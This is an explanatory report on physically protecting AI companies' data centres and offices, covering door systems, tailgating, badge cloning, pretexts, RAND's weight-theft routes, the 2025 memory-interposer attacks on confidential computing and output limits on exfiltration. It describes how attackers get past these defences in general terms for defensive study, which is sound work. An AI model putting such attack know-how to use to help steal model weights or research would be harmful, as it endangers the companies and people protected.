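# Physical access to AI data centres and offices: tailgating, badge cloning and visitor verification

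## What is protected, and how a controlled door works

Physical access control means deciding who may enter a building, floor or room, and recording each entry. Offices, hospitals and army bases mostly do this with badges and electric locks. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) control access to their data centres, which house the computers that train and run their models, and to the offices where their researchers work. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US policy research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 ways to steal an AI model. Seven involve unauthorised physical access, including getting past the door system.

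### The assets and where they sit

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over an enormous body of data until the model performs well. The file can run to terabytes. RAND singles out weights because all the costly data, research and computing behind a model go into producing them. The computing reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the file avoids these costs and needs only some computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture to run it. The structure of the weights may reveal that architecture.

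Weights belong in a data centre, but some researchers still kept them on their laptops, according to *Security*, a conference talk by Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force. Thiergart expected companies to phase this out.

The data centre also holds the training cluster, thousands of specialised processors wired together to work on one model at once. The cluster is too big to carry off, but the weights have to pass through its memory while it runs.

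Encryption keys are short secret numbers that turn scrambled data back into readable data. If a company encrypts its weights, a thief who steals a disk can't read them without the key. Both data centres and offices contain keys. Those that decrypt the weights should be kept in a key management system, a dedicated store that controls their use. Employees carry a different kind of key, a small hardware device that they use to prove their identity when they log in, and keep it in their pockets or on their desks during the day.

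Unpublished research is the hardest of these assets to locate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines it as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean training data. These ideas are valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They are also small. A terabyte file takes time to copy and shows up on a network monitor, but a training trick may fit into a few sentences, and participants in the RAND workshop thought an overheard phone call could be enough to leak a major one. The code is on servers and developers' own drives, while the rest is mostly in the office, in documents and chat channels, on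 screens and in people's heads.

### From the fence to the rack

A data centre has several boundaries, one inside another. The outermost is the perimeter, a fence or wall with a gate. The next is the lobby, followed by a staff area of corridors, control rooms and loading docks, and then the data hall, where the machines run. The innermost is the rack, a locked metal cabinet that holds a group of servers.

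Each boundary should let fewer people through than the last. Delivery drivers and construction crews pass the gate, and crews may come every day for months while a site is being expanded. Visitors can enter the lobby but need an escort to go further, meaning an authorised person who stays with them and is responsible for them. Guards, cleaners and maintenance staff can enter the staff area. Technicians who replace failed parts can enter the data hall, as can the electricians and cooling engineers who keep it running, but only a few of these people need to open a rack. Researchers rarely need to enter the hall because they use the cluster over a network, so most of the people who routinely work beside the model weights never need to use them.

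An office has fewer layers than a data centre, often just a lobby, the staff floors and perhaps a restricted room or two. It also has a wider mix of people: employees, job candidates, caterers, cleaners and guests.

The General Services Administration, which manages US government buildings, has a guide for federal agencies called *Physical Access Control Systems 101*. It grades such zones by what a person could reach by moving about freely. A controlled area, such as a lobby, gives no immediate access to anything valuable and requires one proof of identity, such as a badge. In a limited area, a person might be able to reach an asset, so two proofs are needed, such as a badge and a PIN. An exclusion area gives direct access to assets and requires three proofs: something the person has, something they know and a bodily trait such as a fingerprint.

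A data hall is plainly an exclusion area on this test, but an AI office is a more awkward case. If the asset is a diagram on a whiteboard, an open-plan research floor gives direct access to it, and the federal rule would require a badge, a PIN and a fingerprint from everyone coming back from lunch. It is hard to imagine a company doing that. Under the guide, the company could instead split the area so that the riskiest material has its own smaller room, but this works only as far as researchers are willing to keep their ideas in that room.

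### The parts of a controlled door

*The Basics of Physical Access Control* (Brennan, 2024) lists six parts in a basic system: a credential, a reader, a lock, a door-position switch, a request-to-exit device and a controller. The system's software adds an event log.

The credential is whatever a person presents to get in, such as a badge, a phone, a PIN or a biometric trait. The reader beside the door picks up the credential's data and sends it to the controller as a string of ones and zeros. Usually the controller, not the reader, determines whether to grant entry. The controller is a small computer that should sit on the protected side of the wall, where nobody standing at the reader can touch it. It checks the data against a list of valid credentials and the doors and hours allowed for each. A central server keeps the master records. According to the US Defense Department's design criteria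 for electronic security, *UFC 4-021-02* (Whole Building Design Guide, 2025), a local controller can keep processing entries when its link to that server fails.

The most important difference between types of lock is what happens in a power cut. A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, while a fail-secure lock stays locked from the outside. Magnetic locks, which hold a door closed with a continuous current, are normally fail-safe. WBDG says designers should choose them last, because a blackout can leave an unstaffed building unlocked.

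The door-position switch in the frame detects whether the door is open or closed. The exit device can be a button, a push bar or a motion sensor on the inside. It signals that someone is leaving, so that opening the door does not set off an alarm. On some doors it also releases the lock. Motion sensors are the weakest option because they can trigger when nobody means to leave. For new doors, the Defense Department prefers a switch built into the exit hardware. People must always be able to get out freely. A site may ask staff to badge out, but the door must still let them out if they don't.

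The event log stores the time, date and details of everything the system registers, under labels such as "Access Granted" and "Door Forced Open". Security staff can search it by person, door or period.

### One entry, from badge to relocking

An engineer arrives at a staff door and holds a badge to the reader. The reader powers the chip in the badge, reads its data and sends it to the controller. The controller finds a match on its list, checks that the badge is valid for this door at this time, releases the lock for a few seconds and logs "Access Granted" under the badge holder's name. The engineer pulls the door open, and the position switch changes from closed to open. No alarm sounds because a valid read came just before. Once the engineer is inside, the door swings shut, the switch returns to closed and the lock engages. If the door had stayed open too long, the system would have raised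 a "door held open" alarm. If it had opened without a valid read or an exit signal, the system would have raised an alarm for a forced door.

Nothing in this sequence counts people. *Automatic Access Control Systems*, guidance from the British government's former Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), says that the lock releases if the control panel authenticates the credential, and otherwise the door stays locked. The position switch detects only whether the door is open or closed. The log entries are therefore the same whether an engineer walks in alone or with two strangers close behind, as long as the door shuts in time.

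When someone uses a badge, the log records the name of its registered owner, who may not be the person holding it. A PIN is slightly better evidence of who is at the door, although a bystander can watch someone type it, and a fingerprint is much better evidence. Neither shows or limits how many people then walk through.

Some software features help with the counting problem, but they track badges rather than people. Anti-passback refuses entry to a badge that the system already records as inside, and needs a reader on both sides of every door. WBDG says it makes it possible to know who is in an area at any given time, but a person who follows a colleague in without using a badge isn't counted. Software that enforces two-person integrity, the rule that nobody may be alone in a sensitive room, has the same limit because it also relies on card reads. Detecting bodies takes extra equipment at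 the door, which the Defense Department's criteria describe as "not commonly required".

### Three ways past the door

The simplest way to defeat a controlled door is to follow an authorised person through it without presenting a credential of one's own. This is called tailgating. When the authorised person knows about it or helps, for instance by holding the door, it is called piggybacking. The Defense Department distinguishes the two terms, but in everyday use tailgating covers both, and the distinction matters only when the authorised person's consent is relevant. Tailgating exploits the time between the lock releasing and re-engaging, so it works even when every component works as designed, with a valid badge, a correct decision by the controller and a door that closes on time.

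An intruder can also use a borrowed or stolen badge, or a clone, which is a second credential that the door system cannot tell from the original. This exploits the first part of the chain, from credential to reader to controller, where the system takes valid data as proof of a valid person. The log then records an innocent employee's arrival, which makes the intrusion harder to spot afterwards than a forced door. *PIV in PACS* (2009), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, warned that many door systems in federal buildings did not assure the cardholder's identity, and that people could easily clone or counterfeit the cards. The level of assurance depends on what the reader checks. For example, the Defense Department's staff card gives little or no confidence in the holder's identity if the reader takes only its identifying number, but very high confidence if the reader verifies the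 card's digital certificate along with a PIN or a biometric.

The remaining way is to get somebody to open the door. An intruder might use a pretext (a false story or role), such as posing as a repair technician with an appointment or a new employee who left a badge at home. The target could be the receptionist who issues visitor badges, the guard who can release a door by hand, or the administrator who enrols new credentials. Their decisions override the controller's or feed into it, so a visitor badge issued on a false story works like any other visitor badge. Human checks have a poor record when they amount to a glance. Before a presidential directive of 2004 called for a common federal identity card, most federal facilities let people in on sight of a badge. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access*, this practice led to counterfeit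 badges, duplicated cards and social engineering (manipulating people into giving access).

Insiders are people with legitimate access, such as employees or contractors, who misuse it. They need none of these methods because the door is meant to open for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define theft by what a person does with the information, not by whether the badge was valid.

### Classes of attacker and levels of security

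How much protection a building needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on their people, time, money and prior access. It pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should withstand attackers of that class.

| Class | Attacker | Level | A system at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | can likely stop amateur attempts |
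| OC2 | Professional opportunist: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | can likely stop most opportunistic attacks |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate (ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million) or an insider | SL3 | can likely stop syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | Routine operation by a leading state agency: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | can likely stop most such operations |
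| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states: 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

RAND's wording is weaker for the highest level, where it claims only that protection is plausible. RAND drew up the levels for model weights in 2024, and the 2026 study extends them to unpublished research. A company can choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its research, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

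The scale is only a rough guide to physical access. It describes the three lower classes mainly by their skill in information security, and includes physical operations among the listed professions only from OC4 upwards. Yet following an employee into a lobby takes no hacking skill and almost no money. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on how feasible purely digital attacks are for each class, but their answers about unauthorised physical access varied widely.

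## What an intruder can do once inside

The loss from an intrusion comes after the intruder gets past a controlled door, when they read a screen, plug in a device, open a server or leave with a disk.

### Seven physical routes

RAND lists seven ways in which physical access can help someone steal model weights, with real cases for most of them.

| Route | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
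| Direct access to sensitive systems | Reaching a server or computer by breaking in, impersonating someone or doing a job such as cleaning | Attackers posing as night janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London |
| Planted portable devices | Leaving a USB stick or similar device for an employee to plug in | A device found in a car park on a Middle East base infected the US Defense Department in 2008 |
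| Devices in other locations | Reaching a work laptop or phone in a home, in a hotel or at a border | News outlets reported the suspected copying of a US commerce secretary's laptop on a trip to China in 2007 |
| Evading the access control system | Attacking the digital locks, cameras or alarms that protect a building | Researchers at the security firm F-Secure copied hotel master keys |
| Penetrating hardware security | Opening or disturbing a chip designed to keep secrets | Researchers have recovered encryption keys that linger in frozen memory chips |
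| Armed break-in | Sending trained people who may drug or attack guards | Robbers overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre |
| Military takeover | Seizing the site with soldiers | Myanmar's army broke into data centres across the country on the day of the 2021 coup |

Only some of these routes require entering the company's buildings. Employees take laptops outside, where the building's badge readers can't protect them, and old disks are easy to find if the company throws them away without wiping or shredding them. An intruder who does enter a building can pretend to work for any service with access to the right room, even one unrelated to the computers.

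In the 2007 Chicago robbery, the attackers incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the site's fourth break-in in two years. The modest haul suggests that the attackers wanted the hardware rather than the data, so the case is better evidence of weak guarding than of espionage.

RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 data breaches that US government bodies had made public, of which almost 12 percent (nearly 2,400) involved some physical element. RAND warns that the source may define "physical element" differently from its own study, and a loose definition could include lost laptops as well as burglaries. The figure shows that physical breaches happen regularly, but it covers US data breaches in general, so an AI company can't use it to estimate its own risk.

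### Why encryption alone is not enough

Encrypting the weights defeats a thief who takes only the disk, but RAND argues that it does not stop someone who can touch the machine. That person can install a hidden keystroke recorder to capture an employee's password at the next login, or plant a program that runs when an authorised user opens the data. They don't have to break the encryption, because the machine decrypts the data for the legitimate user.

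A visit of a few minutes can lead to a loss weeks later. The intruder doesn't need rare skills, either. In 2024, they could buy a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gave an outsider remote control of a computer.

Encryption can protect data on a disk or travelling over a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing is meant to protect data during that work. The processor sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts whatever that area stores in main memory, using a key that stays inside the chip. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the aim as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. A company could then run its model on a cloud provider's servers without the provider being able to read the weights.

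The company also needs to check that the distant server has this protection switched on, which it does through attestation. The processor produces a signed report on its own state and the code it is running, and the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Intel sells two versions of the technology. SGX protects part of a program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a real one). AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

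Most AI work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's GPUs have their own confidential mode. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that the protected virtual machine encrypts data and places it in a shared area of memory, and the GPU then copies and decrypts it. This mode requires a central processor that supports TDX, SEV-SNP or a similar feature from Arm. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote user of Nvidia's later Blackwell chips checks an Intel report and an Nvidia report together, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the checks succeed.

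The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next big step in protecting weights. RAND includes it in the measures for SL4, provided the environment withstands physical attacks.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which show that the main server products do not meet this condition. Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. The interposer can observe or redirect traffic on the memory bus, the wires that connect the processor to its memory.

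The encrypted memory traffic contains repetitions, which *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies as a major root cause of Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The processor mixes the memory address into the encryption, so the same value looks different at two different addresses. But if the processor writes the same value twice to the same address under the same key, the encrypted result is identical, and an observer can see the repetition without being able to read the data. Where only a few values are possible, the observer can work out which encrypted form belongs to which value and compile a dictionary.

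Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers did not have this weakness, because they varied the encryption with every write, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel moved to repeatable encryption on servers to raise that limit to a terabyte. Large AI models need memory on that scale, so going back to the old design would not protect them.

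Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed **WireTap**, which uses a passive interposer that only reads data. They used the interposer to compile a dictionary of predictable data on older, DDR4-based Xeon servers ("3rd Gen" in Intel's 2025 *TEE.fail* notice), and then extracted the key that signs SGX attestation reports. The hardware cost less than $1,000 second-hand, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

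**Battering RAM**, developed at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, uses an active interposer that cost less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers. The interposer makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory, so an attacker can reach protected contents through an unprotected address. Intel confirms that the team could both read and write SGX-protected memory. Intel and AMD had already introduced defences against BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same group. Battering RAM gets round them by creating the false addresses while the server is running, according to the talk announcement *Past the Perimeter* (TU Graz, 2026).

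**TEE.fail** extended WireTap to DDR5, the newer type of memory. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers, again for less than $1,000, whereas an earlier study had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They extracted an Intel attestation key from a TDX machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's chips. The feature AMD had added to hide encrypted memory from hostile software does not hide the signals on the wires.

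For TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues needed access to the memory socket, and they also had to modify the kernel, the core of the server's operating system, to steer the data they wanted onto the wires they could watch. Confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from an operator with full control of the software, so the attack does defeat it. However, needing to modify the kernel is a serious second obstacle for an outsider who has followed an employee into a data hall, and a cleaner with an interposer but no administrator access could not carry out TEE.fail alone.

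### What a stolen attestation key is worth

An attacker with an attestation key can make an unprotected machine look protected, though the key doesn't give direct access to the weights. Chuang and colleagues used their key to sign false Intel reports, and they presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They could then run GPU workloads without protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation. They didn't have to break into the Nvidia chip, because the false Intel report had removed the link between the GPU and the machine it was supposed to be in.

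If a company sends the decryption key for its weights to any server that passes attestation, an attacker who can reach the service that sends the key could set up an unprotected server, pass the check with a forged report and receive the key. The attacker could forge the report using an attestation key taken from a server they bought, so nobody would have to enter the company's building.

An intruder inside the building can take secrets more directly, from the memory of the company's own servers. RAND notes that many experts think a full set of weights is too large to leak through this sort of indirect observation. The key that decrypts the weights is much smaller, and an attacker who has it needs only a copy of the encrypted file.

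Intel and AMD do not treat these attacks as faults in their products. Intel has not issued a public vulnerability number and points to a 2021 publication that excluded physical attacks on this type of encryption from its guarantees. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also rules out a mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both designs assume that the data centre's operator keeps intruders out. RAND observed in 2024 that confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs did not protect against physical attacks.

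This division of labour is reasonable, but it makes the argument for confidential computing partly circular. A company may adopt confidential computing so that it doesn't have to trust everyone who can reach the machine, but the protection holds only if the operator controls that access.

### Responses in 2026

A complete fix would require new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the encryption engine of existing processors through an update. Some newer Xeons have an optional integrity check, which Intel says gives additional protection against false addresses like those used in Battering RAM. The check doesn't make the encryption less repetitive. In September 2026, Sakurai concluded that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic that year.

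Most of the new proposals instead try to prove who holds a machine. Sakurai's own system, TEE Anchor, uses the unique identifier in each processor. The server's owner signs a certificate for that identifier. A remote user compares the certified identifier with the one in the attestation report and rejects the server if they differ. A forged report fails this test because the manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen attestation key to the chip it came from. The extra check took about five thousandths of a second. Intel has released a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

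These schemes defend against an attacker who pretends that a machine at home belongs to a trusted data centre, but not against an intruder in the data centre who has compromised a machine with a genuine certificate. Sakurai excludes that case and leaves physical security to the organisation.

It is debatable how hard such an attack would be in a working data centre. KU Leuven suggests that maintenance staff could provide the access and says the attack would leave no trace. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an online essay by an employee of Ritual, which uses the technology, calls the same kind of attack "loud". Someone has to get the equipment past guards and biometric checks, fit it to a live system and retrieve the results, and several people may notice. Both views can be right, since a guard could see an attack that leaves no trace in the server's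 records. The essay estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes once the attacker is at the machine, so most of the difficulty is in getting there and staying unobserved.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The size of the weights is a defence against remote theft. RAND suggests that researchers who need to run their own code on the weights could do so on a server that limits its output, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, one terabyte of weights would take

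1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 400,000 bytes per hour = 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years.

A thief may not need the whole file. Models still perform decently when each weight takes up only 4 bits, and in models that divide their work among specialised parts, a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to about 28 years. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the two reductions together would make the file 16 times smaller and cut the time to about 18 years.

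The limit has to apply to all accounts combined. RAND also mentions a monthly allowance of one gigabyte for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but with all 50 it would take 20 months, or two months at the smaller effective size. RAND's more general suggestion would prevent this by keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year. The experts it consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would not work and would severely hamper legitimate research.

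Someone standing at the server may be able to avoid the limit. A pocket-sized drive that writes 500 megabytes a second can store a terabyte in 33 minutes.

Physical access removes the network bottleneck, but the comparison between 285 years and 33 minutes is too simple. It assumes that the intruder finds a complete, decrypted copy in one place, on a machine that accepts the drive. In a well-run data hall, the stored copy is encrypted, and the working copy may be spread across the memory of many machines, each holding only a fragment. The intruder would also need a way to log in and a working port, and would still have to leave the building with the drive.

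### Sabotage and interruption

Sabotage can leave a company without a working model or with an altered one, whereas theft does not affect the company's own copy. RAND's study covers only theft, so a high security level for weights does not measure protection against sabotage.

Sabotage is in some respects easier than theft, because a saboteur doesn't need to find the weights, get round the encryption or take the data away. Output limits are therefore no defence against it. The most exposed target may be outside the data hall, because the machines depend on power and cooling equipment elsewhere on the site.

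Interruption is the simpler form. A fault in a few of the cluster's processors can stop a whole training run. Companies prepare for ordinary faults by saving the model's state at intervals. After a stoppage, they can restart from the last saved copy, losing the work done since then and the time needed for repairs. Replacing destroyed equipment takes longer.

Undetected tampering can do more lasting harm because nobody knows there is anything to repair. An intruder who can change the training software, the data or the weights may affect the finished model. Battering RAM's ability to write to protected memory is therefore important in itself. WireTap's interposer can only read it. One safeguard is to compare the software in use with a protected reference copy. RAND recommends this as a defence against theft and notes that companies can extend it to protect the integrity of the whole system.

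The best-known case of sabotage through physical access is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site. The attackers had state resources but still needed someone to enter the site. According to a Yahoo News report that RAND cites, they set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside, and the mechanic allegedly delivered the malware on a USB device.

### What an office yields

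An output limit that would delay the theft of model weights for centuries does almost nothing to protect a research idea. A training trick described in 500 bytes of text would pass through RAND's limit in less than five seconds. Someone could also memorise it and carry it out without touching a computer.

For this reason an office can be a better target than a data hall. A person walking through a data hall learns little from looking at the machines, but in an office they may see results on a screen, read a whiteboard or overhear researchers discussing why an experiment failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to acquire research ideas and 38 to acquire weights. Their participants rated personal approaches and other non-technical routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

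Even an intruder who doesn't understand the conversations inside can hide a microphone to record them for someone who does. Recorded sound can also reveal what people type. RAND cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers identified passwords, at least in some circumstances, from keyboard noise picked up by a phone's microphone.

An unattended laptop combines several of these risks. It may contain research code and documents, and if it is unlocked, it may also be logged in to internal systems. Disk encryption protects a laptop far better when it is off than when a researcher has stepped away and left it open. An automatic screen lock, which RAND includes even at SL1, shortens the time an intruder has to use an open laptop but doesn't eliminate it, and a device planted on the laptop can still take effect when the owner returns.

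Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that fewer people, rooms and devices hold all of it. An intruder who reaches one desk then learns less. This also hinders researchers, who often make progress by talking to people outside their own project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect strict security to disrupt daily work more when a company is protecting ideas than when it is protecting weights.

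### Physical and remote attacks compared

A remote attacker can try many companies at once and, if working from abroad, may never be within reach of the police. RAND acknowledges that physical attacks carry a higher risk of capture and often a heavier punishment. About 88 percent of cases in the breach collection it cites had no recorded physical element.

Attackers may be able to extract secrets from deep inside a chip remotely, so even perfect physical security would not remove the risk. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only method of extracting the root secret behind attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processor.

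RAND answers that a capable attacker can get someone else to take the risk. If a device or building is easy to reach, the attacker can anonymously hire local criminals, "with nearly no risk to themselves". RAND gives no example of such a hiring. Because the argument depends on easy access, it is convincing for an employee's home or a lightly guarded office, where the task may be to take a laptop or leave a device, but much weaker for a guarded data hall. A hired burglar could steal a server but would be unlikely to carry out an attack like TEE.fail, and specialists who could are harder to recruit anonymously. RAND makes a similar point about armed break-ins, where the attackers' training and resources make them easier to trace to their sponsor.

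Physical access matters more as a company improves its digital defences. If the company keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection, a remote attacker has no ordinary way in, and someone has to carry the attack inside. ESET, a security company cited by RAND, found 17 families of malware that used USB devices to enter such networks over 15 years, and suspected state involvement in all of them. Isolation can also fail by accident, and one expert told RAND that classified networks of this kind made unintended connections about 300 times a year.

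Many attacks combine physical and remote access. A planted device turns one short visit into lasting remote access, and a stolen laptop may provide the login for a later intrusion. RAND advises against relying on strong security in one area to make up for weak security in another, since a thief needs only one working route.

RAND's experts disagreed widely about physical routes, as they did about other methods that academics seldom study and few attackers use. Across all the methods RAND considered, they agreed more about amateurs and criminals than about state agencies. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, so the published scores are rough summaries of opinion rather than measurements. Publicly known cases can't settle the disagreements, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become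 public.

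## Tailgating, and doors that admit one person at a time

Tailgating takes no tools, because an employee's own badge opens the door. Anyone close behind can walk in before it swings shut.

A shorter release time does little to prevent tailgating, because it limits how long the employee has to start pulling the door but not how long the door then stays open. Doors also have to close slowly enough for someone on crutches to get through, which leaves time for a second person to follow.

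*A Framework for Data-Driven Physical Security and Insider Threat Detection* (2018) describes a test scenario that shows how little an investigator may learn from a badge log. Two people, K and V, entered a University of Oslo building at 22:41 on K's card. K used the card again for the lifts and a third time to enter the eighth floor. V then took the stairs to the ninth floor and opened the office of a colleague, P, with P's passcode, apparently having watched P type it earlier. That evening's records therefore include K's card three times and P's passcode once, but they do not identify V. If P had already gone home, an investigator could notice that the office was opened after P left, but would still not know who opened it.

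### The Anthropic lobby incident

On 15 April 2026, a man got into Anthropic's lobby in San Francisco by following closely behind an employee who had swiped a badge. A security guard rushed to stop him. The man showed the guard an envelope marked with the name of a top Anthropic executive. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest, according to The Wall Street Journal, which viewed records of the incident.

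Five days earlier, an attacker had tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In a criminal complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the suspect, who has pleaded not guilty, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he planned to burn the building down. The man at Anthropic was much harder to notice because he entered quietly, right after a valid badge read.

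At Anthropic, a man got past the door and an employee, who may not have noticed him, before a guard caught him in the lobby, the zone with the least to steal. Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024.

Anthropic tells its security staff to calm people down and not to detain them. That is sensible with an agitated visitor, but it means the doors beyond the lobby have to stop anyone who ignores the guard and keeps walking. The company also tracks people whose behaviour worries it, whom a guard can recognise but a badge reader can't. A spokesman told the Journal that the company already knew of several of the people involved in incidents reported to police.

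The incident is weaker evidence of whether lobby security would stop a thief. This man wanted to pass on a warning, so he had a reason to talk to a guard. Someone coming to copy research would have tried to look like an employee on the way to the lifts.

Other buildings had similar intrusions in the same year. Alcatraz's *58% of Americans Can't Name the Security Failure Behind Intruder Breaches* (2026), a press release from a company that sells door security, describes one from May. A man followed a Harvard student through a gate and then a badge-controlled door, neither of which stopped a second person from entering, and allegedly tried to force his way into the student's room. In July, another man entered a restricted area of 30 Rockefeller Center in New York by following an employee who had swiped a badge, and confronted a television presenter before security staff detained him.

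### Why employees let strangers in

People learn to hold doors long before they have a badge. The psychologists David Rosenbaum and Joseph Santamaria filmed almost 150 people leaving the student union at Penn State University. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *After you, please*, they see the custom as an unspoken agreement to minimise everyone's combined effort. Rosenbaum's most important result, according to the association's *More Reasons to Be Nice*, was that people held the door longer for two followers than for one. The study did not look at badge doors, but if the habit carries over, employees will feel the strongest urge to hold the door at busy times, when several people arrive together.

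Crowds also make strangers harder to spot. Most employees of a large organisation don't know every colleague, and *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (2021) notes that they will hold a door out of politeness, especially for someone who is well dressed and smiling. In one of its scenarios, an intruder in a uniform with a printed badge follows staff in during the lunch rush.

A uniform gives a stranger a believable reason to be in the building. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Don’t Need AI to Get in, Just a High-Vis Jacket*, an opinion piece, describes a visitor with a hard hat and clipboard who looks slightly inconvenienced. Employees are reluctant to delay a contractor who seems busy, and many are unsure whether questioning visitors is part of their job.

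Someone an employee recognises may no longer be allowed into the building. In an example from Elon University's *Protect your building access*, an employee holds the door for a colleague carrying boxes of doughnuts, who may have lost their job that week. The university suggests holding the doughnuts instead while the colleague swipes a card.

Challenging someone is harder than helping them because it sounds like an accusation. Aurigemma and Mattson (2017), in *Privilege or procedure*, point out that this makes tailgating different from most computer security problems. An employee can choose a strong password without speaking to anyone, but to stop a tailgater they have to enforce a rule on another person, who may be their boss. A junior lawyer, for example, will find it harder to stop a partner than the other way round.

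Some people may also think the job belongs to somebody else. In the survey behind Alcatraz's *As AI Data Centers Become America's Most Valuable Real Estate* (2026), 47 percent of Americans assumed that a person on duty was mainly responsible for stopping an intruder. Even for willing employees, vigilance is mentally demanding and impossible to sustain for long periods, according to *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (2022), so a company that relies on it also needs other layers of defence.

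### How often it happens

Few published studies measure how often office workers hold secure doors for strangers, and most of the available numbers come from opinion surveys. Alcatraz's *Tailgating* (2026) reports that 45 percent of 2,000 US adults had experienced or seen someone entering a secured building without using their own credential. That suggests the practice is common, but Alcatraz has a product to sell, and its figure counts someone who saw this once in twenty years the same as someone who sees it every morning.

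Surveys of professionals have similar problems. Aurigemma and Mattson cite one from 2014 in which 71 percent of information security executives considered their organisations vulnerable to tailgating. Security Magazine's *Tailgating a common courtesy and a common risk* reports that 69 percent of security executives thought such breaches were steady or rising. Boon Edam, which makes turnstiles, ran that survey and asked the executives to answer based on what they had seen in the media.

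The best direct measurements are more than 25 years old and come from US airports. In late 1998 and early 1999, government testers tried 173 times to enter secure areas at eight major airports and succeeded 117 times, or 68 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Aviation Security* (2000). This is not a tailgating rate, because the testers used other methods besides following employees through doors. They also rode unguarded lifts, walked through cargo buildings and drove through unstaffed vehicle gates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Investigators Breeze Through Gaping Security Holes at Airports*. But most of the intrusions that ended with a tester on board an aircraft would have failed if employees had made sure doors closed behind them, challenged followers or taken other required steps.

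In a related test by researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, a stranger visited employees in their offices and asked for their electronic office key, and 59 percent handed it over. In a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands, only 3 percent had said they would do so. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a summary from a British centre for research on security threats, attributes part of this difference to optimism, since people tend to think they are better than others at resisting manipulation. Giving away a key is a bigger favour than holding a door, so the share of people who would hold a door for a stranger could be even higher, though the Twente visitors had a prepared story and time to tell it.

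The difference between 3 and 59 percent is a good reason to distrust what employees report about themselves. Aurigemma and Mattson surveyed US Defense Department staff who had all passed training on tailgating, and got 239 usable responses from 1,380 invitations. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated their intention to comply with the rules at about 6.66. They were less sure that they could enforce the rules on colleagues, rating this at 5.87. Seniority increased people's sense of control over tailgating only if they felt reasonably able to control their co-workers.

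The study measured people's intentions rather than their behaviour at a door. Aurigemma and Mattson also limit their conclusions to organisations with a respected chain of command, and warn against assuming that people in a Silicon Valley start-up would interact in the same way. An AI company with an informal culture may have fewer employees who fear their boss, but possibly also fewer who feel entitled to stop a stranger.

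### Training and the one-badge rule

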